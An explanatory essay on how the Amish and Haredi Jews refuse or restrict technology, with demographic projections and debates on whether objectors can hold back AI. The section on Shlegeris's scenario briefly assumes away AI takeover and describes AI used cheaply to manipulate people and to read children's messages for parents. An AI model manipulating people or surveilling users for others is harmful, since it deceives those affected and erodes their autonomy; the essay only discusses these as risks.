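# Religious refusal of technology and what it suggests about the future of AI

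## What religious refusal of technology is and why it matters for AI

Religious refusal of technology means declining, for reasons of faith, to use a technology that other people use. In January 2026, a group of rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey, planned a communal fast against artificial intelligence (AI), according to Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* That spring, some Amish businessmen in Holmes County, Ohio, were using the chatbot ChatGPT to write emails and draft contracts, according to Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*.

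The Amish are a Christian group, most of them in rural North America, whose congregations set common rules on dress, work and machinery. The Lakewood rabbis are Haredi Jews, whom *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) describes as Orthodox Jews who interpret Jewish law and tradition strictly. Hasidic Jews, who follow the leaders of particular dynasties, are a subset of the Haredim. The Amish and the Haredim both form refusing communities, groups that live together under shared rules limiting technology and penalise members who break them. Neither group refuses all technology. *The Amish approach to AI* (Prospect, 2024) notes that Amish woodworkers make furniture at industrial scale with compressed-air tools, and Keene calls the internet the economic lifeblood of Haredi communities. Believers elsewhere have had similar disputes over printing in the Ottoman Empire, interest-bearing loans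 in Islamic finance, and embryo research among Catholics and evangelical Protestants.

These cases have drawn new attention because people outside the communities are now asking whether anyone can decline AI. After watching an AI tool competently summarise a research article, an internet scholar asks in the Prospect essay whether academics could hold an "Amish-inspired conversation" about what they want such tools to do. Whether the Amish are a good model depends on what they do, and "refusal" covers several different things.

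### Refusal, restriction, exemption and campaign

An Amish worker who travels by horse and buggy instead of owning a car is refusing a technology. He does so whatever his neighbours drive, and he needs nobody's permission. One such man, who operates a computerised saw near Lancaster, Pennsylvania, told The New York Times that "not using cars is a way of keeping us together", according to an excerpt on the blog Amish America. In February 2026, senior rabbis of the Gur Hasidic dynasty published a letter forbidding any interaction with AI, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

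Restriction allows a technology, but only in certain forms, places or uses. For example, Prospect describes Amish families who keep a telephone in a shed so they can make business calls without making the phone part of home life. Much of what outsiders take for refusal is restriction, and a community can move from one to the other without announcing a change of principle. Ayala Fader, an anthropologist who studies Haredi communities, told Keene that leaders who wanted a total ban on the internet in 2012 soon realized it was impossible and settled for filters.

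An exemption is legal permission not to follow a rule that still binds others. A mother seeks one when she asks a school, on religious grounds, to admit her child without a required vaccine. Exemptions become important once a technology is compulsory, so an employee whose manager requires her to use a chatbot might need one, while a person who is free not to use it does not.

A religious campaign is an organised effort by believers to change the law or public funding for everyone, including people who do not share their faith. For example, parishioners might petition their legislature to stop paying for research on human embryos. On AI, Jewish Vues reported that Pope Leo XIV has urged governments to oversee algorithms and protect workers from large-scale job losses.

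Refusals, exemptions and campaigns are easy to confuse, partly because the same people may pursue several at once, but they need different things to succeed. A refusal needs members who comply. An exemption needs a court, legislature or employer willing to grant it. A campaign needs support from officials or voters who may have no religious reason to agree. Evidence about one is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, the Amish have lived without cars for a century, which is evidence about Amish churches but not much evidence about whether a church could keep cars away from other people.

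Much religious activity around AI falls outside all four. The Catholic Church has worked with Microsoft and IBM on a commitment to AI ethics, and it invited Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, to speak at the release of *Magnifica Humanitas*, the pope's formal letter on AI. *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (Conwill, Scheirer and colleagues, 2026) lists this alongside meetings between AI companies and Protestant, Hindu, Sikh and other leaders. The people involved want to shape the technology, so counting them as refusers would exaggerate how much refusal there is.

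### What sets religious refusal apart

Many people with no religion avoid AI because they distrust it, dislike its output or see no use for it. Religious refusal may last longer, as much because of how believers live together as because of what they believe.

One is authority. Someone who decides for herself to give up social media can also decide to take it up again. In an Amish church, the elders discuss whether a new technology is likely to affect family, community and spiritual life, and the congregation then has a rule. Haredim look to the heads of religious academies, called yeshivas, and to the leaders of the Hasidic dynasties. This authority has limits. Byron points out that no central body governs traditionalist Orthodox Judaism, so the Lakewood decisions could not bind Haredim everywhere, and some other Haredi groups mocked them. Keene told Byron that a rabbi's strictness makes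 no difference if nobody observes the rule. A strict public letter is much better evidence of what leaders want than of what members do.

Members also face penalties for breaking the rules or leaving. An Amish church can shun a baptised member, which may mean that relatives stop eating or doing business with him. In Haredi communities, informal pressure can also be effective. One leader would discuss the Lakewood meeting with Keene only anonymously, because appearing in a non-Haredi outlet would threaten his relationships in the community. Such penalties discourage people from using forbidden technology and give those who do use it a reason to hide it, so outside observers probably undercount them.

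Religious communities that refuse a technology teach their rules to their children, so the refusal can outlast the adults who began it, which a boycott by adults tends not to do. The Lakewood rabbis told schools for boys and girls to warn pupils directly about AI, as Lakewood Alerts reported in *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers*. Keene writes that homes without television are the norm in Haredi enclaves, and Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) opens in an Amish living room without a television. Children raised in such homes have no television to give up. Teaching does not always work, though. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* notes that some Amish young people have easier access to smartphones than the average Amish adult.

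The last difference is in the reasons. Survey research on autonomous weapons offers a careful way to put it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, separates opposition on principle from opposition that depends on expected consequences. To measure the principled kind, the researchers asked people whether they agreed with three statements:

- machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control
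- autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms
- the use of lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

A person who opposes autonomous weapons because they might hit civilians could change her mind if they became more accurate, but a person who thinks a machine should never decide to kill would have no such reason to change hers.

Part of the Haredi case against AI has the second form. The medieval commentator Rashi taught that living by the Torah, the Jewish scripture and its teaching, means toiling (*ameilut*) at its study. The leader who spoke to Keene anonymously objected to getting a Torah commentary for the Sabbath meal "at the push of a button". He wanted people to open the book, find a question and work out an answer, because the process is part of what makes the study holy. On this view, an excellent AI commentary is no better than a poor one, and may be worse because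 it leaves the reader less to do. This objection therefore doesn't weaken as chatbots improve, unlike objections based on their mistakes.

The same rabbis also had worries that do depend on consequences. They feared that people would become addicted to chatbots, form false relationships with them and lose the ability to cope with friction in real ones. A safer product or a good filter might address some of these worries. Amish reasoning gives more weight to consequences, though not mainly financial ones. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Amish leaders told Ems they worried that new technology might diminish people's sense of purpose. Michigan Public (2013) reported that when the Amish make decisions about a technology, they always consider whether it will hurt their way of life. They can decide that it won't. The broadcaster visited an Amish workshop in Pennsylvania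 with 19 employees, which had drills, saws and nail guns and ran its electric tools from solar panels and a diesel generator instead of the public grid.

Principled objections to technology can also be secular. The three statements about weapons don't mention God, and Fader told Keene that the rabbis were voicing some of the same complaints that appear in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, a newspaper for American academics. Unlike most academics, the rabbis have a community that can turn a complaint into a rule and teach it to children.

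### How it differs from the Luddites

People who decline a technology are often misleadingly called Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The Luddites were skilled workers fighting over wages and the control of work. Prospect describes them as shrewd labour activists, at a time when unions were illegal, who attacked only the machines that threatened their livelihoods. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025), a commentary from a Washington research institute, says the workers objected to owners using machines to take wealth and power from them. The commentary is advocacy, meant to persuade journalists and lawmakers to take up the Luddites' cause against AI companies, but it agrees with Prospect on what the dispute was about.

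An employer could in principle have settled the Luddites' dispute by paying the weavers properly and giving them a say in how the machines were used. No such offer would satisfy a rabbi who thinks that study without toil is not study. The Luddites also attacked other people's machines, whereas an Amish family that keeps its telephone in a shed leaves its neighbours' telephones alone. There is some overlap, since believers worry about jobs too and the pope's requests to governments include protection for workers. But a theory of why workers resist machines does not by itself explain why an Amish business owner turns down a profitable technology.

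### Frontier AI, AGI and how far AI has spread

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines it similarly, by comparison with the most advanced AI of the day. Because the frontier moves, a community that allowed ordinary models but forbade frontier ones would have to keep revising its list of forbidden models.

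Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Bengio and colleagues call it hypothetical. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition and notes that many definitions come from the companies building the models, each with its own product in mind. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has speculated that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. However AGI is defined, it matters for refusal. A carpenter without a car can still sell gazebos, but it is less clear how a community would earn its living without something that could do most of the bookkeeping, design and correspondence its competitors need.

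A few companies do most AI development. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, and universities working on their own produced one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The United States accounted for 50 and China for 30. Researchers at Epoch AI choose the models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or heavy citation, so the figures describe only the top of the field. Hardware supply is even more concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making almost every leading AI chip.

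AI use, by contrast, is very broad. In 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI announced that its models reach more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses, according to CTV News. But use is uneven. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put it at over half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use is not the same as refusal, since a person without an internet connection has not declined to use AI.

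AI has also reached devices that religious communities had considered safe. According to Israel National News, the Lakewood rabbis became alarmed after learning that people could call AI services from phones with no internet connection. In Israel, a committee of rabbis runs a telephone authority that blocks unwanted numbers, but American Haredim have no equivalent.

### Three questions

The first question is whether refusal lasts. One view is that refusing communities will keep their rules and grow faster than the people around them, because they have many children and high retention, meaning most of those children stay as adults. The opposing view is that members come to need the technology for work and adopt workarounds, which are products or practices that follow the wording of a religious rule while providing much of what it forbids.

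A second question is whether refusal changes the law. Some hold that determined objectors can bring about technological restraint, a decision not to develop or deploy something that somebody had strong reasons to want. Others expect displacement, in which the activity continues elsewhere, with another funder or by another method. A more modest view is that believers mostly win exemptions for themselves without changing the general rule.

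Views differ on whether religious refusal could change the speed or direction of AI. The sceptical view is that a few million abstainers make no difference to companies with a billion users. A second is that religious bodies could influence what AI companies build and which uses governments permit, without slowing the technology down. The most ambitious is that believers could help slow frontier AI itself by supporting laws that bind the few companies able to build it.

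## The view that refusing communities will last and outgrow the rest

The case that refusing communities will last rests mainly on birth rates. In *Shall the religious inherit the Earth*, the political scientist Eric Kaufmann (2010) argued that the more religious people are, the more children they have, so religious populations were growing while many Western intellectuals thought religion was losing. Secularists could lose ground even if they won every debate, because most people take their religion from their parents and never read the debates.

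In an interview quoted by Beliefnet, Kaufmann said that secular liberalism is individualistic and therefore goes with later childbearing and smaller families. At the book's launch, according to the Wilson Center's *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, he said that fundamentalist women in developed countries still had more children despite higher incomes and more education, which usually go with lower fertility. He thought fundamentalists might reverse the spread of secularism within a century. He expected loosely attached believers to drift away, leaving a committed core whose large families would supply the growth.

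The economist Robin Hanson makes a longer and bleaker forecast from similar premises. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he recalls mocking science fiction in which technology stands still for centuries and groups that resist innovation flourish, but he now expects roughly that. His fullest account, *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, starts from the fact that fertility has been falling around the world for about 250 years, with only temporary local reversals. He thinks large enough payments to parents would raise fertility, but he doubts that voters and elites would accept the shorter schooling, earlier marriage and reduced gender equality that higher fertility might involve.

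World population will then fall, and the economy will shrink with it. Hanson expects innovation to fall faster than the economy, partly because populations will be older and research has diminishing returns. He thinks the decline will start in about 40 years and last several centuries. Meanwhile, a few groups will keep doubling in size. Refusing new technology usually leaves a group behind its neighbours, but the disadvantage is small when there is hardly any new technology to refuse. Eventually these groups will dominate by outbreeding everyone else, as Hanson says Christians did in the Roman Empire.

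In Hanson's account, a group has to be insular as well as highly fertile, because members who absorb world culture will absorb its birth rate too. He points out that even nations with quite different cultures have converged over recent centuries, and he thinks only the Amish and a few others are isolated enough. He is sure enough of the forecast to suggest that economists start simplifying their ideas so that Amish-like rulers might want to keep them. But he concedes that these societies would have to run a whole economy and defend themselves, that some might assimilate as he thinks the Mormons did, and that a declining but still powerful civilisation could force its culture on them while they are small. His main exception is that full AGI or an end to ageing could prevent the decline.

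### The arithmetic of growth

A short formula shows why anyone takes such small groups seriously:

growth per generation = (children per woman ÷ 2) × retention

The formula divides by two because each child has two parents. It ignores deaths before adulthood, which are rare in these communities, and people who join from outside, who are rare among the Amish but not among the Haredim. With six children per woman and 87% retention, each generation is 3 × 0.87 = 2.61 times as large as the last. If a generation lasts 28 years, the population doubles in 28 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.61 years, or about 20. A group with six children per woman grows as long as it retains more than a third of them, so it can lose half its young people in every generation and still grow.

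Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish, counting children, lived in North America in June 2026. It reports that families average five or more children and that retention is at least 85%. Staetsky's *Haredi Jews around the world* (2022) gave the first estimate of the worldwide Haredi population, about 2.1 million around 2020, with 58% in Israel and 34% in the United States. The table applies the formula to both totals as starting populations.

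| Children per woman | Retention | Growth per generation | Years to double | Amish after 100 years | Haredim after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 87% | 2.61 | 20 | 13 million | 65 million |
| 5 | 85% | 2.13 | 26 | 6 million | 31 million |
| 4 | 87% | 1.74 | 35 | 3 million | 15 million |
| 6 | 50% | 1.50 | 48 | 1.8 million | 9 million |

Even at the fastest rate, the two groups together would number about 78 million a century from now, just under 1% of the current world population of roughly eight billion. They would take about 235 years to reach eight billion. The demographer Lyman Stone similarly estimated in *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) that the Amish would need more than 200 years to equal the population of the United States.

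The Amish and Haredim would become the majority sooner in Hanson's scenario, because the rest of the population is shrinking. If other people averaged 1.4 children per woman, their numbers would halve every two generations, and the two groups would outnumber them in about 170 years. This is the calculation most favourable to Hanson, and it requires both groups to keep up their present growth for six generations while multiplying several hundredfold.

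### How Kaufmann's predictions fared

Isabel Juniewicz (2022), in *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, compared later data with what the book said about its groups. Some of the book's predictions are for dates still decades away, but fertility and retention had both fallen in most of the groups it relied on.

Kaufmann expected the United States to become more religious, but the share of Americans with no religious affiliation rose, and evangelical Protestants declined, especially among the young. He also pointed to the Quiverfull movement, evangelicals who reject birth control and want very large families. Its core numbered only tens of thousands, so the prediction depended on its influence over a much larger number of homeschooling parents. Homeschooling grew from 2.2% of American pupils in 2003 to 3.3% in 2016, then fell to 2.8% in 2019. In 2016, only 16% of homeschooling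 parents gave religious instruction as their most important reason. These measures are indirect, because no survey counts Quiverfull families, but they do not suggest a fast-growing movement.

Hispanic Catholics were expected to add to religious growth through immigration and larger families. Their fertility in the United States has since fallen below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep a population steady. Fewer than half of Hispanic teenagers now identify as Catholic, and almost a third have no affiliation.

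Mormon growth fell furthest short of the projections. The book cited a projection of 63 million members by 2080, which assumed 30% growth per decade, a conservative rate at the time. The church's own count rose from 14.1 million in 2010 to 16.7 million in 2020, or about 18%. The number of new children in the church each year fell from 121,000 in 2010 to 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic could have affected it.

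Juniewicz found that Muslims averaged fewer than three children per woman in the Middle East and North Africa, and were at or below replacement in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia banned oral contraceptives in 1975 and kept restrictions on them until 1996, yet its birth rate fell steadily. Muslims are a growing share of Europe's population, but between 2005 and 2010 they averaged only 2.2 children per woman there, and their share grew largely because other Europeans had so few children.

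Two smaller European groups also fell short of expectations. The Laestadian Lutherans of Finland averaged 5.5 children in the 1980s. In Larsmö, a town where many of them live, the rate in 2019 and 2020 was between 3 and 3.5. In Urk and Staphorst, the Dutch towns that Kaufmann named as strongholds of orthodox Calvinism, the number of births had been flat for 30 years.

Juniewicz found two clear exceptions, the Haredim in Israel and the Old Order Anabaptists, a family of churches that includes the Amish. The retrospective also distinguishes claims that the book treated as one. The evidence that strict believers outgrow moderate ones within a religion is fairly good, but the evidence that they outgrow everyone else in their country is weak outside Israel. The world may well become more religious for some decades, but mainly because Africa's population is growing while largely secular East Asia's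 is starting to shrink. Few of the believers in that forecast refuse any technology.

The general weakness in Kaufmann's argument is that believers have long had more children than their neighbours without reversing secularisation. Religious families in France were already larger in the eighteenth century, but France is now among the more secular countries in Europe because people left religion faster than believers could replace them. According to a review in Discover, Kaufmann admitted that secularised societies had not returned to religion. His forecast has also softened. MercatorNet's *Shall the religious inherit the earth?* reported that he expected secularism to reverse around the middle of this century. He later predicted, in *Why Is Secularization Likely to Stall in America by 2050?*, that the United States would keep secularising for decades and then level off.

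### Newer figures for the Amish and the Haredim

Amish growth has continued since the retrospective appeared. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, in *Amish fertility in the United States*, compared two independent sources, a federal household survey and a large database built from Amish registries. The survey has no question about being Amish, so they identified likely Amish households by their use of Pennsylvania Dutch, lack of a telephone, and farming. Both sources gave just over six children per woman. The survey data stop in 2021, so they would not show a fall since then.

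Elizabethtown College says that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, but its totals, 318,390 in 2017 and 421,200 in 2026, imply a doubling time of about 22 years. Growth in the latest year was 2.5%, a rate that would double the population in 28 years. One year is too short to establish a trend, particularly when the count relies on almanacs, settlement directories and reports from local correspondents.

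Two Israeli research institutes disagree about the size and growth of the country's Haredi population. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, count 1.31 million Haredim, growing by 3.45% a year after allowing for people who leave and join. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, count 1.45 million and put growth at 4.2%. The forecasts for 2065 are 5.1 million and 6.4 million respectively. The lower figures come from an algorithm that identifies Haredim in government records, partly by where they live and which schools they attended. The higher forecast appears to follow official projections, which other researchers have criticised for leaving out departures.

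Both institutes find that Haredi fertility has fallen by about one child per woman in two decades. Regev and Miletzky put it at 7.3 births in 2003 and 6.2 in both 2020 and 2023. Young Haredim are also marrying later. If fertility averaged five births from now on, there would be 3.8 million Haredim in Israel in 2065, or 18% of the population, compared with 23% at the current rate.

Most people who grow up Haredi stay. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* found that 13.3% of adults aged 20 to 64 who grew up Haredi had left. The institute also counted about 59,500 adults who had joined from outside, slightly more than the 53,400 who had left. Staetsky, using Israeli and British data, estimates that about 20% eventually leave. In the Israeli study, 64% of leavers still called themselves religious or very religious, so many of them want to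 keep the faith with fewer restrictions.

The average also hides large differences. Only 5.4% of Hasidim had left, compared with 26.4% of Sephardi Haredim, whose families came from North Africa and the Middle East. Hasidic women also have more children, 7 on average against 5.3. Putting those figures into the formula, Hasidic numbers would double in about 16 years and Sephardi numbers in about 29. The calculation ignores moves between streams and people who join from outside, more than half of whom are Sephardi. Even so, it shows how a community could become more insular over time without anyone changing their mind, and this is the part of Kaufmann's argument that has held up best. (The Amish show a similar pattern, with stricter groups generally keeping more of their children.)

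### Land, contact with outsiders and AI

One objection is that the Amish will run out of land. Farmland near the old settlements has become expensive, and Juniewicz notes that the Amish groups with the fewest farmers also have the lowest fertility and retention. Farming may not be the cause, since less traditional families could be quicker to give it up. Juniewicz expects some fall in fertility, retention or both before the Amish reach 1% of the American population, which is three or four doublings away. A reader of Hanson's essay argued that a country of 300 million Amish could not live in small rural communities, and that cities would expose them to the culture they avoid.

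So far the Amish have found room. They founded 43 new settlements in the past year, and none dissolved. Many have moved from farming into manufacturing. Haredim need housing rather than farmland, and most of those in Israel prefer large cities. Regev and Miletzky report that Haredi home ownership fell from 69% to 66% in 2022–2023, and that young couples are buying smaller flats further from the main Haredi centres. Limited land seems likely to slow growth but not stop it, at least for the next few doublings.

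Contact with outsiders is the harder problem, because growth produces it. A country can excuse a small minority, but not a large one, from some duties. Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* reports that Haredim make up 23.5% of Israelis eligible for military service, and that the Israel Democracy Institute expects this share to reach 40% by 2050. The institute also estimates that Israel's economy could be 10% smaller if Haredim do not integrate. An army and a tax system that depend on non-Haredim would come under increasing strain, as would the arrangement that lets many Haredi men study full time.

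Economic pressure is already changing Haredi schooling. Primary schools in the government-supervised State-Haredi track had 1,322 pupils in 2014 and 23,918 in 2026, or 7.8% of Haredi primary pupils. Regev and Miletzky attribute this growth mainly to steadier funding for the schools and lower costs for parents. Amish families feel outside pressures too. Stone found that fertility in one Ohio settlement fell by about as much as the national rate, though from a far higher level, and suggested that Amish businesses expose families to the ups and downs of the wider economy.

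Defenders of the demographic case reply that contact with the outside world also leads those least suited to the life to leave, so those who remain raise the next generation. Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran argue that this happens among the Amish, and they think the selection is partly genetic. They put the Amish leaving rate at 18–24% in the past and 10–15% more recently. These figures don't establish genetic selection, because leaving could also have become less attractive as the outside world grew stranger to Amish teenagers. The trend is the opposite among Haredim in Israel, where leaving is more common among people born in the mid-1990s than among older adults. In that younger group, leavers far outnumber joiners.

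High fertility can also end quickly. Arab women in Israel averaged 6.2 births in 1973, slightly more than Haredi women at the time. They now average 2.6. Haredi women averaged only 4.8 births in 1955. Their fertility rose as full-time religious study became the norm for men, then began to fall in the early 2000s, around the time Israel cut its child allowances. Haredi fertility has changed too much in 70 years to be a good basis for a 170-year projection.

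Haredim depend on outsiders for modern medicine as well as subsidies. Staetsky calls them a "demographic hybrid", with traditional family sizes and modern life expectancy. If they lived to only 40 on average, as many people did in the past, their numbers would take 35 years to double at the same fertility, instead of 18 to 20. This is a problem for Hanson's argument that insular groups will suffer little from a pause in innovation. They may not miss inventions that nobody makes, but they would suffer if a shrinking economy could no longer supply the hospitals, vaccines and medicines it does now.

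A growing community also doesn't necessarily keep refusing the same things. In Israel, 69% of Haredim used the internet in 2024, up from 28% in 2008, while their numbers grew rapidly. Demography can show that there will be more Haredim, but not which technologies they will use.

Juniewicz remarks that if AI transforms the world within a decade or two, today's birth rates hardly matter, because children born now will have had little influence by then. Hanson grants the point in principle but gives human-level AI only "off chances" of arriving before the pause in innovation he predicts. The weakest premise of his forecast is probably that AI will stay below that level for about 40 years and then through centuries of decline. A smaller population means fewer inventions only while people do most of the inventing, which might no longer be true if AI could do research. Some insular groups might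 still grow in such a world, but the civilisation around them would no longer be in decline, and it is unclear whether they could earn a living there.

### Using AI to keep the world out

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has made a different argument, in which powerful AI arrives and helps closed communities to last. He does not claim to be confident in it. To reach the scenario, he first names four bigger dangers and assumes that the world avoids them:

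- AI systems do not take over, and broadly do what people want.
- No single person or government gains overwhelming power through AI.
- Governments share the wealth, for instance through a basic income paid for by taxes on AI companies, so nobody needs a job to live.
- No central authority settles how far AI may help people protect their beliefs. Governments neither force every AI to show users other viewpoints nor allow complete freedom to shut them out, and something like current norms continues.

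In that world, Shlegeris expects outside culture to become more frightening. AI could produce and test new social movements and forms of entertainment much faster than people can. Manipulation would also get cheaper. At present, only the very rich are worth a skilled person's time to study and get money from, but cheap AI labour would make everyone a worthwhile target. He thinks parents who wanted to protect their children from all this would be right to worry.

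The same technology would make isolation easier. Today, parents who want to keep mainstream culture out have to check books and websites themselves, find other families who agree, and often accept inferior substitutes. An AI could write thousands of enjoyable novels that fit their values, and teach university-level calculus without ever mentioning evolution. It could also read every message a child receives and alert the parents to signs of doubt. Children from closed communities often grow up without the qualifications and contacts to get good jobs, but this would no longer be a disadvantage if nobody had to earn a living. And if medicine stopped people from dying of old age, the elders who set the rules could still be enforcing them a thousand years later.

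Shlegeris thinks most people, if they had to choose between a belief central to their identity and a general principle of following the evidence, would keep the belief. He expects that if one AI told them their faith was mistaken, they would switch to another that said otherwise. Many of his friends disagree, and expect that people who could think longer and more clearly would revise such beliefs.

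The argument depends on higher retention, and the growth formula shows which communities that would affect most. For the Amish, who have six children per woman, perfect retention would shorten the doubling time only from about 20 years to 18. But a church that now keeps half its children, and whose members average four each, would go from no growth to doubling every 28 years if it kept them all. Higher retention would therefore most help groups that now lose many of their young people, such as the conservative Christian homeschoolers whom Shlegeris uses as his example.

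The most plausible step is that books, lessons and filtering will become cheaper. The most speculative is that people will live longer, and the claim that rules could last for a thousand years depends heavily on it. The fourth assumption is also fragile. Governments already regulate schooling and child welfare, and a society that knew parents were using AI to read all of a teenager's messages might not stick to current norms.

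The shared wealth could also weaken the communities, because a basic income would pay for leaving as well as staying. The fear of losing work and family support is part of what keeps members in now. Filters may not address people's reasons for leaving. Adar Anisman, head of research at Out for Change, an Israeli organisation for former Haredim, told The Times of Israel that people often leave for a different lifestyle or quality of life rather than over faith.

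Shlegeris's communities would also have to use AI heavily. If a community obeyed the Gur rabbis' ban on any interaction with AI, its members would have to keep checking books and watching teenagers themselves.

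## Two views on whether objectors can hold back a technology for everyone

A community that refuses a technology can last for centuries without changing what outsiders use. Scholars disagree about how often objectors have held a technology back for everyone. Some think societies give up useful technologies fairly often and then forget that they did. Others think somebody will eventually build anything that is possible and worth having, so objectors can affect only when and where it is built.

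Most of these scholars came to the question through AI rather than religion. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the main debates about AI's future are really philosophical disagreements about how technology has changed and will change. If so, those debates depend heavily on how people interpret a fairly small number of historical cases.

### The view that restraint is common

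Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a promising technology. He listed about 160 candidate cases and said that many still needed much more analysis. He describes some of these cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal blog Verfassungsblog.

Some of his examples are delays that nobody chose. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, a device for passing thread across a loom, in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Other examples are deliberate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a type of radiological weapon. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Nobody built the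 bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

Maas thinks such lists undercount restraint. People remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, but mostly forget cancelled projects. They may also assume afterwards that those projects would never have worked. This is a good reason to expect more cases than anyone has found, but it doesn't show how common restraint is. To show that, Maas would have to compare his candidates with all the promising technologies that people went on to build, and there is no obvious way to list those.

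AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The reason may be an ethical concern, a risk to other people, or a risk that the decision-maker doesn't believe in. A government that gave up a profitable technology to satisfy religious voters, without sharing their beliefs, would count, but an Amish farmer who gives up a car for the sake of his own family and church probably would not.

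The group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them:

- Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reduce warming. It might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented research into it.
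- Many countries have blocked or limited nuclear power, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Italy banned it outright. In the United States, safety regulation made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

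In all three cases, social norms did much to hold the technology back, especially where enforceable rules backed them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have risked a fine, and doctors might have refused to deal with it again. Regulators also have reasons to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. A few scientists can have a lot of influence while a field is small. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

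Religion is not the main explanation in any of the three cases, and Maas does not give it as the cause of any example in his essay. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists 11 plausible cases that the group has not investigated. Dietary restrictions are the closest to religion, but they are usually rules for a community's own members. Some others, such as the genetic engineering of humans, have religious opponents but also many secular ones. So this research is evidence about religious campaigns only by analogy. It shows that moral objections can stop valuable technologies, but the people who stopped them were mostly scientists, regulators, activists and voters.

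### The view that somebody will build it

The best-known form of the opposing view is the technological completion conjecture. Bostrom (2009) proposed in *The Future of Humanity* that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A capability is something a technology allows people to do, such as fly, and there may be several ways to achieve it. If funders neglect one way, researchers may find another, or better instruments and general knowledge may later make the neglected way easy enough to develop with little effort.

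The conjecture sets no deadline, so a campaign could delay a technology for 200 years without refuting it. Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability need not use it. He says the conjecture would be false if people never developed some possible technology even though research continued. Maas's cases might be examples, but none has lasted long enough to settle a claim about the indefinite future. If Robin Hanson is right that innovation will stop for centuries as population falls, the conjecture would not apply during the pause.

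A technology can arrive without wide support because, as Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development*, one person or a small group may want it enough to build it. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 enthusiasts had built most of it.

Competition makes the argument more urgent because it suggests that important technologies will arrive soon, not just eventually. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They have an interest in this conclusion, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement.

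People who doubt that objectors can hold back a technology begin with simultaneous invention. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. If either Bell or Gray had refused on religious grounds, the world would still have had telephones. These cases are strong evidence that one person's refusal makes little difference, but much weaker evidence about whether laws can hold back a technology, because nobody was trying to stop Hall, Héroult, Bell or Gray.

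On this view, a country that refuses a technology with large and quick advantages will fall behind those that accept it. Barnett and colleagues give three examples of governments that tried to control such technologies and failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s but gave up within about five years as the software spread online. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but could not stop the growth of Protestantism.

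The British ban also changed where people used the machines without stopping them. Sandberg finds the same pattern when governments withdraw money, as when American states paid for stem cell research that the federal government would not fund. He adds that bans affect research and business more than the technologies themselves. Scientists usually work openly and want grants, and companies fear lawsuits, but drug smugglers are already breaking the law, so a ban deters them less.

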